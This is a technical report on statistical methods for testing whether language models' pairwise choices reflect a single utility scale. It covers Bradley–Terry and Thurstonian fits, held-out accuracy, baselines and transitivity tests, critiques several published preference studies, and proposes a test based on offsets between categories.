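If a language model picks A over B in all 20 trials, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is −0.97 for a score gap of 3, −0.13 for a gap of 5 and −0.001 for a gap of 10. A wider gap always fits better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

Other comparisons can keep the gap finite. If B sometimes beats C, and C sometimes beats A, then moving A far above B would make one of those results very improbable. Ford's condition for finite estimates is that there is no way to divide the options into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition in terms of a graph. If an arrow runs from each option to every option it has beaten at least once, a path of arrows must lead from any option to any other.

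A language model that followed one ranking without any noise would fail this condition, because the top half of its ranking would win every comparison with the bottom half. Its choices would be perfectly coherent but would have no finite scores. Real models can come close to this. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times, and it gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs.

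*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that the probability of finite estimates approaches 1 as the number of trials per pair grows. If a model has a 99% probability of picking A, 20 trials will be unanimous 82% of the time, but 300 trials will be unanimous only 5% of the time. Extra trials don't help at temperature 0, where the answers hardly vary.

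The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a small penalty on extreme scores or a few imaginary results. Adding half a win to each side of the 20–0 result makes the odds 20.5 to 0.5 and the gap 3.7. Jee and Shaw add pseudo-counts in this way so that unbeaten and winless films get finite scores. But adding a tenth of a win instead makes the gap 5.3. The choices are compatible with either gap, so the distances between options that almost never lose to one another depend heavily on the strength of the regularization. This is a reason for caution about exchange rates calculated from those distances.

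Lopsided results give imprecise distances even when they aren't unanimous. A 19–1 result implies a gap of 2.9 and an 18–2 result implies 2.2, so a single answer changes the gap by 0.7. Between 10–10 and 11–9, a single answer changes it by only 0.2. Thurstone noted that proportions such as 0.99 and 0.55 aren't equally reliable and weighted them accordingly.

### Measuring the fit

Suppose the researcher fits only the first two pairs from the A, B and C example and holds out the third. A beats B 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Bradley–Terry multiplies these odds to get 7.3 to 1, so it predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. In the held-out trials, the language model picks A only 60% of the time.

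This counts as a success under **held-out accuracy**, because the fit correctly predicted that A would win more often. The measure tests only whether the scores put the options in the right order, so it doesn't account for the language model picking C in 40% of the trials, more than three times as often as the fit predicted.

**Log-likelihood** measures how well the predicted probabilities match the choices. For the held-out pair, it averages −0.92 per trial (0.6 ln 0.88 + 0.4 ln 0.12). A prediction of 50% would have scored −0.69, and the correct prediction of 60% would have scored −0.67. The fit therefore did worse than a coin flip on this pair, even though its accuracy was perfect. The best possible score depends on how noisy the choices are, so a log-likelihood is easiest to interpret alongside that score and the coin-flip score.

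**Calibration** compares predictions with results across groups of pairs. A researcher might collect all the pairs for which the fit gives a probability near 88% and check whether the favored options win about 88% of their trials. This can reveal a fit that is too confident overall, but individual errors can cancel within a group. If half of these pairs had a true rate of 76% and the other half 100%, the group would look perfectly calibrated. A fit that predicted 50% for every pair would also be well calibrated if the researcher listed the two options in random order, though it would not show which option the language model prefers.

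Including the third pair in the fit doesn't solve the problem. The scores of 0.46, 0 and −0.46 predict that A beats B 61% of the time, B beats C 61% of the time and A beats C 72% of the time. Each prediction is wrong by about 12 percentage points, but all three correctly identify the option that wins more often, so accuracy is again 100%.

With equal variances, the Thurstonian model predicts that A is chosen over C 89% of the time. If each option has its own variance, the model can produce any rate from 73% to almost 100%, depending on how much of the noise belongs to B. It still can't produce 60%, because that would violate moderate stochastic transitivity. If the observed choice rates are the language model's true probabilities, they rule out a fixed mean for each option with independent normal noise, but not a mixture of orderings.

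Indices that measure how close the predicted probabilities are to the observed ones can show a good fit even when the choices are random. The Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for an R function, gives an example with 100 random rankings of five items. The goodness of fit is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". This happens because random rankings give choice proportions near 50%, and a model with equal scores predicts 50%. Held-out accuracy would reveal the problem because it would be about 50%, which is chance level.

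### Published fits

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstonian models to 18 open and 5 proprietary language models and measured how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in test pairs. This accuracy rose steadily with language model scale. They interpreted this as evidence that a utility function provides an increasingly accurate "global explanation" of the choices.

Growing confidence could explain part of this rise, as it could part of the fall in cycles. If a small language model follows a consistent ranking in only 60% of its answers, chance will tie or reverse some of its 20-answer majorities, so even the correct ranking would have an accuracy of about 81%, counting ties as half right. At 99%, the accuracy would be almost 100%. Comparing each model's accuracy with the highest accuracy its noise allows would separate greater confidence from better agreement with a single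 scale.

In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven newer language models before using the utilities in an experiment on incentives. They used four lists of options and held out 5% of the pairs in each list (459 to 701 pairs). The options in the first three lists combine a group with a number saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists, and the fourth consists of US policy proposals.

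| List | Options | Mean held-out accuracy | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 0.986 | 0.976–1.000 |
| Animal species | 156 | 0.937 | 0.916–0.959 |
| Countries | 150 | 0.934 | 0.891–0.952 |
| Policies | 136 | 0.921 | 0.889–0.958 |

The mean accuracy over all 28 fits was 0.944. Small differences between models mean little, since an accuracy of 0.92 on 459 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points even if the pairs are independent. They aren't quite, because each option appears in many pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* deals with this by resampling the options 1,000 times and refitting the utilities each time.

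Zhou and Ackerman conclude that "a single coherent utility ranking" describes each model's choices well. But they fitted each list separately, so each model has four rankings, each with its own zero. Their results are evidence that a model orders policies consistently and saved animals consistently. They don't test whether it values both on the same scale. Mazeika and colleagues come closer to testing that, with 500 varied options.

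Autenrieth reports that GPT-5.1's fitted utilities predict 92.79% of its choices among the teaching scenarios, or 9,554 of 10,296 pairs. The utilities were fitted to these same pairs, so the score measures how well they describe the data they came from. It is probably only slightly higher than it would be on held-out pairs, because the fit has 36 pairs for each of its 286 free parameters. The gap could be large in a study that compared each of 500 options with ten others, which would give only 2,500 pairs for 998 parameters.

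The treatment of ties matters more. In 1,018 of Autenrieth's pairs, GPT-5.1 picked each option five times, so there was no preferred option to predict. The other 9,278 pairs had one, but 9,554 pairs were counted as correct in the paper, so at least 276 ties must have counted as successes. If half of the 1,018 ties did, the accuracy on the remaining pairs was 97.5%, and if all of them did, it was 92.0%. The paper's summary table gives a higher share of ties, which leads to the same conclusion. Papers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of ties and the accuracy without them.

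### Baselines

Very simple rules can come close to the accuracy of fitted utilities even when it is above 90%, so comparing that accuracy with the 50% of a coin flip can be misleading. In Zhou and Ackerman's list of religions, the number of people saved may be enough to predict most choices. The paper's examples name six groups, counting atheists. If each group came with the same 28 numbers, for 168 options, only 3% of pairs would have equal numbers. For a language model that always preferred to save more people, a rule that picked the larger number and guessed on ties would be right 98.5% of the time, while the fitted utilities averaged 98.6%. In the paper's examples, every language model's top three options in this list save 1,000 people and its bottom three save one.

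The rule would do worse on animals. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one human is among the three best options and saving 60 cockroaches is among the three worst. A baseline for that list would need to use both the species and the number. The fitted utilities would have to beat that baseline to be evidence of anything more detailed than those two factors.

Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles, one that embodies the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. About two thirds of the pairs therefore compare scenarios of different types. If GPT-5.1 always preferred embodying scenarios to neutral ones and neutral ones to contradicting ones, a rule that used only the type would be right in 84% of pairs. The 92.79% accuracy is a real improvement over that baseline, but a much smaller one than over the 50% expected by chance.

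In Jee and Shaw's film data, baseline accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Their list contains 40 films with both critical acclaim and commercial success, 80 with only acclaim and 80 with only commercial success. GPT-5.4 preferred the films with only acclaim to the purely commercial ones in 87.8% of comparisons, and preferred the films with both to the purely commercial ones in 90.2%. A rule that used only the category would thus be right in about 89% of comparisons between a purely commercial film and a film from another category. Over all 19,900 possible pairs, it would be right in about 69%, if the same rates held and it guessed on the remaining pairs. Reporting accuracy only for the first set of comparisons would make almost any fit look good.

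Another baseline is to use utilities fitted to a different language model. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger. If two models' utilities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, the models will agree on 86% of pairs. One model's utilities would then predict the other's choices nearly as well as many published fits do, which would suggest that much of the accuracy comes from judgments that most models share.

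### Holding out kinds of comparison

Holding out random pairs tests whether the fitted scores predict new comparisons of the kinds used to fit them. If the trained model has a shared value scale, scores fitted to some kinds of comparison should also predict its choices in other kinds.

The language model described earlier ranks 500 options consistently, except that it chooses any of 20 hours of work over any of 20 saved lives. If a researcher holds out a random 5% of pairs, about 20 of the 6,238 will be exceptions, and a fit that predicts all the others correctly will be 99.7% accurate. If the researcher instead holds out all 400 comparisons of lives with hours, the fit will get every one wrong, because it will place the lives far above the hours based on how each group fares against the other options.

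Like Chawla and colleagues, Jee and Shaw hold out a fifth of the pairs at a time. The win rates for their films also allow a rough version of the stricter test. If each category of film had one Bradley–Terry score, how often films with both kinds of success beat films in each of the other two categories would determine how often acclaimed films beat commercial ones.

| Language model | Both vs. acclaimed only (%) | Both vs. commercial only (%) | Acclaimed vs. commercial: predicted (%) | Acclaimed vs. commercial: observed (%) |
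|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7 | 90.2 | 89 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.8 | 89.5 | 85 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2 | 91.4 | 92 | 77.7 |

The predictions are calculated from the two rates to their left. All three are in the right direction, but two are too high by about 14 points. This is only weak evidence against a single scale, because each rate averages over films of very different strength, and adaptive sampling chose many of the pairs because they were close. A proper test would refit the model to individual films without any comparisons between acclaimed and commercial ones, then predict each of those comparisons and check the log-likelihood as well as the direction.

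If a researcher holds out comparisons between two kinds of outcome, other comparisons must still link those kinds. To predict choices between lives and hours of work, a researcher needs comparisons of each with something else, such as money, and enough of them that the link doesn't depend on one or two pairs. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes money, labor and saved lives, so it would allow this test if a researcher asked the model about the held-out pairs directly.

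## Testing one scale against several scales and local rules

A shared value scale, a mixture of orderings and a set of local heuristics can all produce choices that one list of scores predicts well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a pattern of choices that at least one of them can't produce. Some of these patterns are violations of transitivity conditions on choice probabilities, because different models of choice imply different conditions.

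### Which conditions each model has to meet

A Bradley–Terry model, or a Thurstonian model with equal variances, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity because each choice probability depends only on the gap between two scores. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) extends this result to any independent noise with the same distribution for every option.

A Thurstonian model with a variance for each option has to meet only the moderate condition. To prove this, let d(x,y) be the standard deviation of the difference between two scores, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)), and let t(x,y) be the difference in means divided by d(x,y). The model chooses x over y with probability Φ(t(x,y)). Suppose that t(x,y) and t(y,z) are both at least zero, and let m be the smaller of the two. Then

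μ(x) − μ(z) ≥ m·d(x,y) + m·d(y,z) ≥ m·d(x,z).

The first step adds two gaps in means, each at least m times its own d. The second step uses the triangle inequality, d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z), which holds because d(x,z)² ≤ d(x,y)² + d(y,z)² ≤ (d(x,y) + d(y,z))². Dividing by d(x,z) gives t(x,z) ≥ m, so p(x,z) is at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z).

The strong condition can fail even when the options' average scores put them in a clear order on one scale. Suppose the scores of x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then p(x,y) is 0.921, p(y,z) is 0.629 and p(x,z) is 0.745. The strong condition fails because it requires p(x,z) to be at least 0.921, while the moderate condition holds because it requires only 0.629. The choice between x and z is less lopsided than the choice between x and y only because z's score varies so much from trial to trial,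 perhaps because its text is vague.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, prove a more general result for a model in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the two options, which is larger when the options are harder to compare. Choice probabilities fit this model exactly when they meet a marginally stricter version of the usual moderate condition. One of their examples is a 1969 experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates picked one rectangle 85% of the time over a slightly smaller one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over another that had the same smaller area and a different shape. They split evenly between the two smaller ones. These choices violate the strong condition, even though area is a single scale.

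Lives, money and hours of work differ from one another far more than rectangles do. A model that scored all of them on one scale could easily be noisier when it compared unlike things, so failures of the strong condition are weak evidence against a shared scale. The moderate condition is a better test, and it is still much stricter than the weak one. Five options give ten choice probabilities, and of the possible rankings of those probabilities that satisfy the weak condition, fewer than one in 17 also satisfy the moderate one.

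The result for unequal variances also depends on the noise being normal. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss dice named after the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has four sides showing 4 and two showing 0, die B shows 3 on every side, and die C has two sides showing 6 and four showing 2. A beats B in two thirds of rolls, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in five ninths. A chooser that drew each option's score from one of these dice and took the higher would have a majority cycle despite using a single scale.

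Mixtures of orderings can produce majority cycles too. The example of the life, the money and the hour, with three orderings each used a third of the time, is a version of Condorcet's 1785 paradox, in which voters with transitive preferences produce a cyclic majority. Thurstonian models are also mixtures of orderings, since the scores drawn on each trial put the options in some order. The dispute between one scale and several is therefore about whether the orderings scatter around one ranking or fall into a few distinct groups.

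Choice probabilities for three options often can't settle that dispute. In the snack data used in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These numbers fit exactly if everyone has a fixed ranking, with 58% of people ranking the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks and the rest split among three other rankings. They also fit a single Thurstonian scale if the score for fruit snacks varies about 18 times as much as the score for either chocolate.

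Other patterns do separate the explanations. A mixture of orderings can produce the three probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, but a single scale with normal noise can't. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture of orderings can produce them. They also violate the moderate condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* attributes such a pattern to one scale on which x and z are unusually hard to compare, but a local heuristic for that pair would also produce it.

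| Model | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or Thurstonian with equal variances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstonian with a variance per option | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent scores with noise of any shape | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mixture of fixed orderings | No | No | No | Yes |
| One scale, with some pairs harder to compare than others | No | No | Yes | No |
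| Local heuristics | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means that the model's choice probabilities always meet the condition. The fourth row applies only if each choice follows one ordering. Makhijani and Ugander analyze a chooser that instead compares two options on each scale and takes the one that wins on most of them. With the three orderings of the life, the money and the hour, this chooser would always pick the life over the money, the money over the hour and the hour over the life. The left side of the triangle inequality would then be 2, so a model with several scales can violate the inequality if it combines them by majority in every choice.

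A failure of the strong condition is therefore evidence against the equal-variance fit in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, but not against the fit by Mazeika and colleagues.

### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues gave their four lists of 50 items to seven open-weight models and measured how far the choices fell short of the strong condition:

1. They ranked the 50 items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against the other 49.
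2. For every three items x, y and z in that order, they took the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z) and subtracted p(x,z). They counted negative results as zero.
3. They averaged the results over all 19,600 triads. This average is the strong-transitivity deficit.

The three options with probabilities of 0.921, 0.629 and 0.745 would add 0.177 to the sum before averaging. Sampling noise alone makes the deficit positive, because it counts random shortfalls without subtracting random surpluses. Chawla and colleagues therefore estimated the deficit that a single scale would produce with the same number of answers. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' Borda counts into a choice probability, requiring only that the probability never fall as the gap widens and that it equal 1/2 when the gap is zero. They then simulated the answers from this curve 1,000 times and recomputed the deficit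 each time.

The observed deficit was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and list. Every result remained significant at the 5% level within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, with a new curve fitted to each. The median excess over the simulated deficit was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the list of people a car might kill, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. With enough answers, a test can detect a departure from a single scale that is too small to affect almost any choice.

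#### What the test rules out

The curve represents a single scale with independent, identically distributed noise for every item, so the test can reject only that hypothesis. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition, but the counterexample shows that Thurstonian models with unequal variances can violate it. Their narrower statement, that no single ordering with independent and identically distributed noise explains the choices, matches what they tested. The model of Mazeika and colleagues doesn't assume noise of this kind, so the deficits don't reject it.

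Unequal variances could account for deficits of the observed size. If one triad in ten fell short by 0.177, as in the counterexample, and the others didn't fall short, the deficit would be 1.8 points, which is larger than seven of the published median excesses.

One of the paper's examples would be a problem for the 2025 model too. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, which no Thurstonian model with independent scores can produce. But it is one triad out of 19,600, and the researchers presumably picked it because it was striking. Counting significant violations of the weak and moderate conditions would show how common such cases are. The paper names the weak condition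 among its control statistics, but its tables report only the strong deficit and a measure abbreviated "MST". Here "MST" is a residual calculated around each cycle, not moderate stochastic transitivity.

The simulation uses Borda counts as an approximate substitute for scores, which the paper justifies by assuming that the scores are bunched around their mean. But a model that knows the cities well picks the same city almost every time in most pairs, which implies that its scores are far apart. Chawla and colleagues don't report running the test on simulated choices from a known single scale, which would show how often it wrongly rejects a single scale. This missing check matters little for deficits of eight or nine points, but a great deal for one of 0.02.

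#### Fitting several orderings at once

To find out whether several orderings could explain the choices, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. On each trial, the language model follows ordering k with probability π(k). It then either flips a coin, with probability α(k), or chooses according to that ordering's scores. The probability of choosing x over y is

p(x,y) = Σ π(k) [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(s(k,x) − s(k,y)))) ],

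where s(k,x) is the score of x in ordering k. With five orderings, the mixture has 254 free parameters for 1,225 pairs, against 50 for one ordering with coin flips. A prior distribution on the weights π(k) favors using only a few of the five.

The researchers summarize the weights as an effective number of orderings, e^(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)), which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share it equally. When they fitted the mixture to human answers about the runaway car, they found weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of about 2.6. The largest human component protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

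Each cell of the table below gives the effective number of orderings, followed in brackets by the median excess deficit in percentage points. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly.

| Language model | People a car might kill | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) | 4.1 (2.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) | 2.0 (1.9) |
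| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) | 1.0 (4.1) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) | 1.0 (7.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) | 4.5 (5.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) | 3.0* (–) |

The two measures don't agree well. In nine of the 28 cells, the mixture puts almost all its weight on one ordering, although the deficit test rejected a single ordering there too. For choices about half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one of the five largest deficits, yet its mixture has one component. Coin flips can't explain the deficit, because the choice probability α/2 + (1 − α)p still rises with the gap between scores and so satisfies the strong condition. Something other than a few distinct orderings must be responsible in these cases. Candidates include unequal variances, rules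 for particular pairs, and a bias toward certain answer letters, which could matter because each pair keeps the same letters across its trials.

A triangle-inequality test would help here, because no mixture of fixed orderings can violate the inequality. Chawla and colleagues had choice probabilities for every pair and could have checked all the triads, but don't report doing so.

#### Several orderings of city populations

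The mixture also yields several orderings on questions where rival values can't be the cause. For city populations, which have correct answers, four of the seven models have an effective number above 2. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third of the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the dominant component. Triads that include Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, against an average of 5.7%.

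Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral choices. But the fit looks the same in both cases, so the number of components can't distinguish them. A model might be unsure how to weigh an executive's life, just as it is unsure how large Denver is, without holding two systems of value.

The mixture model accounts for Denver by adding orderings with 50 scores each, though most of the scores may hardly differ between orderings. A Thurstonian model could describe much of the same pattern with one extra number, a large variance for Denver. Its predictions would be slightly different. If Denver is either near the top or near the bottom, as in the mixture, it should beat every city in the middle about equally often, whereas under the Thurstonian model it should beat the higher-ranked ones less often. Neither paper fits both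 models to the same choices.

#### Predicting new pairs

The mixture has 254 parameters, so it could fit better just because it is more flexible. Chawla and colleagues therefore compared three models by the mean squared error of their predictions for held-out pairs: an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the same model with coin flips, and the mixture. The mixture matched or beat both other models in most combinations. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and for the people a car might kill, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

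This is the paper's best evidence that one Bradley–Terry scale isn't enough, because a flexible model that only memorized noise would have predicted the held-out pairs worse. The paper adds that the gains appear exactly where the fits find several orderings, and describes cities and jokes as nearly unimodal. This conflicts with its table, where five of seven models have several orderings for jokes and the average effective number is 2.3 for cities, nearly the same as the 2.4 for half-lives. The extra orderings for cities and jokes do little to improve predictions, so they are poor evidence that the models use several orderings in those domains.

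The comparison also leaves out strong alternatives, and any model that can represent departures from a single scale might have made similar gains. Makhijani and Ugander describe one such model, Blade-Chest, designed for competitive games. It gives each player vectors for attack and defense, and the chance of winning depends on how one player's attack matches up with the other's defense. This can produce cycles without any mixture. It would be better evidence that the choices come from several orderings if the mixture beat a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, the Blade-Chest model, and a few rules for pairs of categories.

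#### Whether the components are real

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for the components beyond the choices, and that correlated noise could mimic them. They suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. When they simulated choices from the mixture, the fits recovered the orderings well for one, two and three components, but less well for five. An effective number of 4.9 out of a maximum of 5 may therefore mean only that a few orderings weren't enough.

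Fitting is also mathematically difficult. Makhijani and Ugander prove that, within a broad class of models, any model that can produce a majority cycle has a log-likelihood that isn't concave, so a fitting algorithm may settle on a solution that is only locally best. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly.

The mixtures also combine answers from all four prompts and both orders, so rankings that differ between prompts could appear as separate orderings. The researchers repeated the deficit test for each prompt but report no such check for the components.

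Separate comparisons also don't determine which orderings a model follows. Suppose a model's choices split evenly for every pair among x, y and z. The model could follow x–y–z on half the trials and z–y–x on the other half, y–x–z on half and z–x–y on the other half, or choose at random every time. Each trial contains a single choice, so the data don't show whether two choices came from the same ordering.

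Asking about several pairs in one conversation would provide this information if the model kept to one ordering throughout. In the mixture of the life, the money and the hour, the three answers in one conversation would then never form a cycle, whereas independent answers with the same probabilities would form one a third of the time. But a model can see its earlier answers and might try to be consistent with them, which would make it appear to have adopted one ordering even if it had none.

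### Local rules that look like one scale

Nor does a good fit with one ordering show that a model has a scale. Consider a model that chooses among six options using three rules:

- If only one option saves lives, choose it.
- If both options are of the same kind, choose more lives, more money or less work.
- If one option is pleasant and the other is not, choose the pleasant one.

The options are saving ten lives, saving one life, receiving $500,000, receiving $10, three hours of work on an infographic and six hours of editing a novel. The rule about lives settles eight of the 15 pairs. The rule about options of the same kind settles three, and the rule about pleasantness settles the four that compare money with work. The answers contain no cycles, and utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 predict every answer. With 500 options, the same rules would still produce no cycles and a single set of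 utilities would still predict every answer, as long as each option belonged to one of the three kinds and no two of the same kind tied.

The model never calculates a single number that covers lives, money and work. It compares numbers of lives only with each other and dollar amounts only with each other, and when it compares money with work, it uses only the category. A fitted utility function would still assign a distance between $10 and the infographic, and a researcher might mistake that distance for a price.

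The rules would also stay hidden if the model's choices were noisy. Suppose the model follows the relevant rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks the opposite option. In every pair, it then chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 0.95. Any three options therefore satisfy the strong condition with equality, and the left side of the triangle inequality is 0.95, below the limit of 1. A plain Bradley–Terry model would fit imperfectly, because it predicts more lopsided choices between distant options than between neighbors. But Chawla and colleagues' version with coin flips would fit almost perfectly with a single ordering and α set to 0.1, so their method would report one component. A fixed ranking with occasional random answers would produce exactly the same data.

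### Checking the offsets between categories

The example suggests looking at how categories line up with one another. The following test is this report's own proposal and was not part of any study described above.

Suppose a researcher has six categories of option: money, hours of work, human lives, animals, trees and museum paintings. They first fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons within each category. This gives every option x a score w(x), but each category has its own zero, as in Zhou and Ackerman's four separate fits.

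The researcher then compares options from different categories. If the scores within categories carry over, the log-odds of choosing x from category a over y from category b should be

w(x) − w(y) + o(a,b),

where o(a,b) is an offset that puts the two categories in line with each other. Six categories form 15 pairs. A model with a separate rule for each pair of categories could have any 15 offsets.

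A model with a shared scale has far less freedom. Its score for x is w(x) + c(a), where c(a) is a constant for the whole category, so o(a,b) must equal c(a) − c(b). There are six constants, and adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, which leaves five. The other ten offsets follow from those five, because for any three categories

o(a,b) + o(b,c) = o(a,c).

On a single scale, if the offset for money over work is 2 and the offset for work over trees is 1, the offset for money over trees has to be 3. Exchange rates work the same way. Six currencies have 15 exchange rates, but five of them determine the rest, apart from small gaps that traders can exploit. Six categories form 20 triangles, and if the offsets add up in the ten that include money, they also add up in the other ten.

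This test is stricter than checking for cycles, because offsets can fail to add up even when the majority choices are transitive. If the offset for money over trees were 0.5 instead of 3, the model would still rank typical money above typical work, and both above typical trees. The test also shows where a single scale fails. If the offset between two categories changes with the amounts, the scores within those categories don't carry over to comparisons between them. The rule "prefer money to labor" would produce this result. If each offset is stable but the offsets don't add up across three categories, the model compares each pair of categories consistently, but not all of them on one scale.

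This test needs a modest number of answers. With 400 independent answers per pair of categories, all comparing closely matched options, each offset would have a standard error of about 0.1, ignoring errors in the scores within categories. The mismatch around a triangle combines three offsets, so its standard error would be about 0.17. A mismatch of 0.5, enough to turn a predicted 50% into 62%, would be about three standard errors. All 15 pairs would take 6,000 answers, spread over many options so that one odd item couldn't determine an offset. As with transitivity checks, adaptive sampling would be unsuitable.

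Unequal noise can make the triangle test fail even when the model uses a shared scale. If a model is less consistent when it compares money with trees than in the other comparisons, its log-odds there will be closer to zero, and an offset that should be 3 might be measured as 1.5. Ties avoid this problem because the model chooses two options with the same average score equally often, however noisy the comparison is, as long as the noise is symmetric.

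Crossing points are ties of this kind, and separate rules could easily make them disagree. Suppose the model uses the going wage to compare work with money, so an hour ties with $30, and uses charities' prices to compare trees with money, so 15 planted trees also tie with $30. If it compares work with trees by how many a volunteer can plant in an hour, say 40, then an hour ties with 40 trees when compared directly but with 15 when each is compared with money.

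Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between goods from the fitted utilities, so the rates would roughly agree with one another even if the model's direct choices didn't. The test needs a tie measured independently, from direct choices, for every pair of categories.

#### What the offsets can't separate

Some rules have no ties to measure. The model that always puts lives first chooses one life over any sum of money, so the offset between lives and money is infinite and the triangles that include it can't fail. The same is true of its rule for money and work. A researcher could say this pattern shows that no exchange rate exists over the amounts tested, but a scale on which one life outscores every sum offered would produce the same choices. The results should therefore include the number of category pairs that have a tie.

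A mixture of several scales can make the triangles fail, just as local rules can. In the mixture of the life, the money and the hour, each option beats the next two thirds of the time, so the log-odds are 0.69 for the life over the money and 0.69 for the money over the hour. On a single scale, the log-odds for the life over the hour would be their sum, 1.39, but they are −0.69. Combining the offsets with the triangle inequality can sometimes separate the two explanations, because only local rules can violate the inequality.

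Separate rules can also pass the test if the model learned them from prices that already agree with one another, as market prices tend to. The rules would then add up around every triangle even though the model never combined them. This is less likely for categories without well-known prices, such as a stranger's happiness or the survival of a species.

The hardest alternative to exclude is a single score that has little to do with the outcomes themselves. For example, if a model always picks the text that sounds more positive, its sentiment score covers options of every kind and decides every choice, so the offsets add up exactly. This score also counts as a shared value scale under the definition used here. A model that picks whichever option it predicts most people would pick could pass in the same way.

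Looking inside the model wouldn't necessarily distinguish one scale from several scales or local rules. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate each outcome's utility from the model's internal activations on the outcome's text. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. But a probe could succeed by detecting sentiment, since pleasant outcomes usually have higher utilities.

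Rewording the options without changing their outcomes would separate sentiment from content. "You save a child from terminal illness" could become "A terminally ill child, in pain for months, does not die after all because of you". If the model responds to the outcome, the offset between lives and money should hardly change. If it responds to the tone, every option reworded this way should lose a similar amount of value relative to every other category, and the offsets around each triangle of categories would still add up.

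## Using the fitted scale to predict other behavior

In all the tests so far, a researcher wrote the options and a model picked among them. If one set of scores determines those picks, the same scores should help predict what the model does in other settings. Suppose the fitted utilities put one charity well above another. The model should recommend the higher one to a user who wants to donate, name it when a user asks for a good charity without listing any, and perhaps do better work when that charity benefits. A habit that affects only A-or-B questions, such as a bias toward one answer letter, would not produce these behaviors.

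A successful prediction does not show that a model has a shared scale. The model could apply the same rule about charities in a questionnaire and in a recommendation without having a score that also covers money and saved lives. A failed prediction is also inconclusive, because a model could score outcomes on one scale that has no influence on other behavior, such as how well it writes.

### Naming a favorite without a list

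Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and counted how often a model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The rate rose with model scale and exceeded 60% for the largest models. They concluded that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

Whether 60% is high depends on how many options each question had. A model choosing at random would pick the top option half the time with two options and 10% of the time with ten. Mazeika and colleagues don't state the number of options in their main text.

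A perfect score isn't the right target, because a model can follow the fitted scale without always naming the top option. Suppose a question has ten possible answers whose Bradley–Terry scores are one unit apart, so the model picks the better of two neighbors 73% of the time. If the same noisy scores decided its open-ended answer, it would name the top option 63% of the time. That rate would be 40% if the gaps were half as wide and 86% if they were twice as wide. Depending on the gaps, a rate of 60% could therefore mean that the scale applies fully to open-ended answers or only in part. Comparing the observed share of every answer with the share that the fitted scores predict would distinguish the two.

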